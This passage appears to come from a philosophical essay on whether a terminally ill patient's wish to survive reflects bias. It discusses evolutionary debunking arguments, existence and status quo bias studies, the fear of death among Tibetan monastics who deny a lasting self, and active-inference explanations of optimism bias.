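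Enoch, who believes in independent moral truths, replied in 2010 by supposing that survival, or reproductive success, is at least somewhat good. Selection pushes creatures towards surviving, and so towards believing that survival is good. On that assumption their belief is true, and not by coincidence, although its truth didn't cause it. Street objects that replies of this kind assume the sort of judgement in question. Enoch can say that every defence of our basic ways of forming beliefs is circular somewhere, since we can check our eyesight only by using our senses. That may be a fair defence of moral knowledge in general, but it doesn't help a patient who wants to know whether survival is good, because Enoch has to assume that it is.

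Even if the dilemma succeeds, it shows only that her belief lacks support, not that it is false. It also threatens the belief that pain is bad, which selection encouraged for similar reasons. So she can't use it to argue that she overvalues survival compared with avoiding pain.

The threat is much smaller if the judgement expresses what she values, since there is then no independent truth that evolution could have led her to miss. The history may still prompt her to ask whether she endorses the pull she feels. Judging by her other values, she might decide that she wants the year but that her panic at three in the morning exaggerates how much.

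### Liking what already exists

Metzinger uses "existence bias" for our tendency to do almost anything to prolong our existence. The psychologists Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall used the same term in 2009 for a different tendency, treating a thing's mere existence as evidence that it is good. *Status Quo Institution Bias*, a post on Overcoming Bias, quotes their summary of four studies. In the first two, participants rated an existing state of affairs above an alternative. In the third, imagining an event made it seem more likely, and the more likely it seemed, the better people thought it was. Smiley (2022) gives the example of imagining that a political candidate wins an election. In the fourth, participants found a form more attractive the more common the researchers said it was.

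Such judgements infer "ought" directly from "is". Tworek and Cimpian call this a mainstay of everyday reasoning and point out that slavery and child labour were common throughout history, which does not show that they were good.

Later researchers have mostly tested how far the effect extends. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) reports two studies in which people who resist change tended to prefer long-standing or common things, while people who accept change rated them less favourably. The effect may therefore not be universal. In *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo*, Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen (2024) combined seven of their own datasets, covering 535 people, and found that participants set a higher standard for changing things than for leaving them alone, by about 0.69 standard deviations. This supports a broader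 preference for the status quo, but it is not a replication of the 2009 studies.

None of these experiments asked people how much they valued their own lives. The patient wants to live so that she can meet her grandchild, not because she already exists. She would be making the mistake that Eidelman and colleagues describe if she reasoned, "I exist, so it must be good that I do." Psychologists could test whether this bias affects how people value their own lives by asking two matched groups to imagine being kept alive by a machine. For one group, the machine would already be running, and they could have it switched off. For the other, it would be off, and they could have it switched on. If far more people in the first group chose to live, the status quo would partly explain their choices.

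### The monks who feared losing a self they denied

The wish to survive might also rest on a false belief about what survives. Buddhists traditionally hold that no self lasts from one moment to the next, and that fear of death depends on the illusion that one does. Parfit reached a similar view of the self and thought it should make death matter less. If fear of death does depend on believing in a lasting self, people who give up that belief should be less afraid.

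Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018), in *Death and the Self*, tested this with Tibetan monastics in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Indian Hindus, and Christian and nonreligious Americans. The monastics rejected the self more firmly than any other group. Participants rated how similar they would be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). The Americans averaged 78.7 and the monastics 6.1. Of the monastics, 95 per cent also reported using the no-self doctrine to reassure themselves about death.

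Nearly 1,600 people, including 300 monastics, filled in a questionnaire about what frightened them about dying in a year. On the items about losing the self, the monastics averaged 5.74 out of 7, while the other groups averaged between 3.04 and 3.63. When Buddhist scholars answered as they thought a good Buddhist should, they averaged 2.23. The monastics' overall fear of death, which included fears such as leaving family behind, was not unusually high.

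In another task, participants imagined that they would die in six months and had one dose of a medicine that would give them six more months. If they didn't take it, a stranger with the same illness would get it. Of the monastics, 72.1 per cent would have kept the medicine even if it gave the stranger more than five extra years, compared with between 25.7 and 34.3 per cent of the other groups tested.

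The monastics reported as much belief in an afterlife as the other religious groups, so a lack of it doesn't explain their fear. Nichols and colleagues suggest that, whatever the monastics believe in theory, remembering past experiences and imagining future ones gives them a powerful sense of being the same person over time. Buddhists distinguish between a belief in the self, which argument can remove, and an innate sense of self, which only long meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators.

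The results count against the idea that arguing people out of a lasting self will make them less attached to survival. They don't show that the doctrine causes fear, since monastics differ from lay people in many other ways. Some monastics may think their lives are especially useful to others, which would also explain why they kept the medicine. *Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience* (Garfield 2014), an earlier paper from the same project, also found that religious ideas often had significant effects, but not always the expected ones. It is not an independent replication, because the researchers overlap. Nichols and colleagues want to see tests in other Buddhist traditions.

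Whether the monastics' fear is a bias depends on the standard used to judge it. If there is no lasting self, fear of its destruction rests on an illusion, but if there is one, their doctrine is mistaken and the fear may be reasonable. Either way, someone who sincerely believes there is no lasting self and is terrified of its destruction has inconsistent attitudes.

### Wishful thinking that keeps an agent going

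The wish to survive can also distort beliefs. In active inference, an agent acts to make its observations match its expectations, which also serve as its preferences. Some defenders of the theory argued in 2024 that all thinking is therefore wishful, in the neutral sense that we look for the observations we wish for. Someone who expects to be drinking coffee makes some. If there is no coffee in the house, her expectation will be wrong however strongly she holds it. But when the evidence doesn't settle a question, an agent that chooses what to look at can keep a false belief for a long time.

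They use this to explain optimism bias, the tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones. Because of the second law, everything that keeps an agent in order eventually breaks down. An agent that learned only from seeing this happen should become a pessimist. But an agent that keeps itself going has to act as if there are still ways to do so. They call this assumption its most basic belief, "I exist", and conclude that any agent that exists is an optimist. Such an agent preserves this belief by learning more from good news than from bad.

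Optimism of this kind can help an agent survive. A woman who overestimates how far exercise will reduce her risk of cancer may exercise more and end up healthier than if she had done nothing, though not as healthy as she expected. Optimism can also do harm when effort can't succeed. In one line of research, optimists' immune systems responded better than pessimists' to short periods of stress, but worse when the stress lasted more than a week. This may be because the optimists kept struggling with problems they couldn't solve.

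The argument from existence to optimism is less convincing. Anyone who believes "I exist" is right, and the belief doesn't imply a false forecast. A person can correctly believe that lunch will help keep her alive today and that she will be dead in a hundred years. The mathematics of planning also allows an agent to prefer one outcome and predict another, as the patient does if she hopes to live but expects to die. So an agent doesn't have to be optimistic to keep itself alive, although one that acts on its hopes and chooses its own evidence may easily become optimistic.

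The evidence for the bias is also open to dispute. The psychologists Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that some apparent optimism is a statistical artefact. If 5 people in 100 will get a disease, the other 95 could all correctly say that their risk is below average. The same defenders also report that rats given psilocybin behaved more optimistically, measured by how much they engaged with their surroundings. But this behaviour may not show a bias, because a rat that badly wants food will try for it at low odds even if it judges the odds correctly.

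We can ask the patient what she thinks her chances are. She may say 60 per cent when the true figure is 20 per cent, and that belief may get her through months of treatment. It may also lead her to accept another round that has almost no chance of helping. If the year is worth 20 units to her and the burden of treatment is 3, she doesn't need the false belief, because a 20 per cent chance of the year is worth 4.
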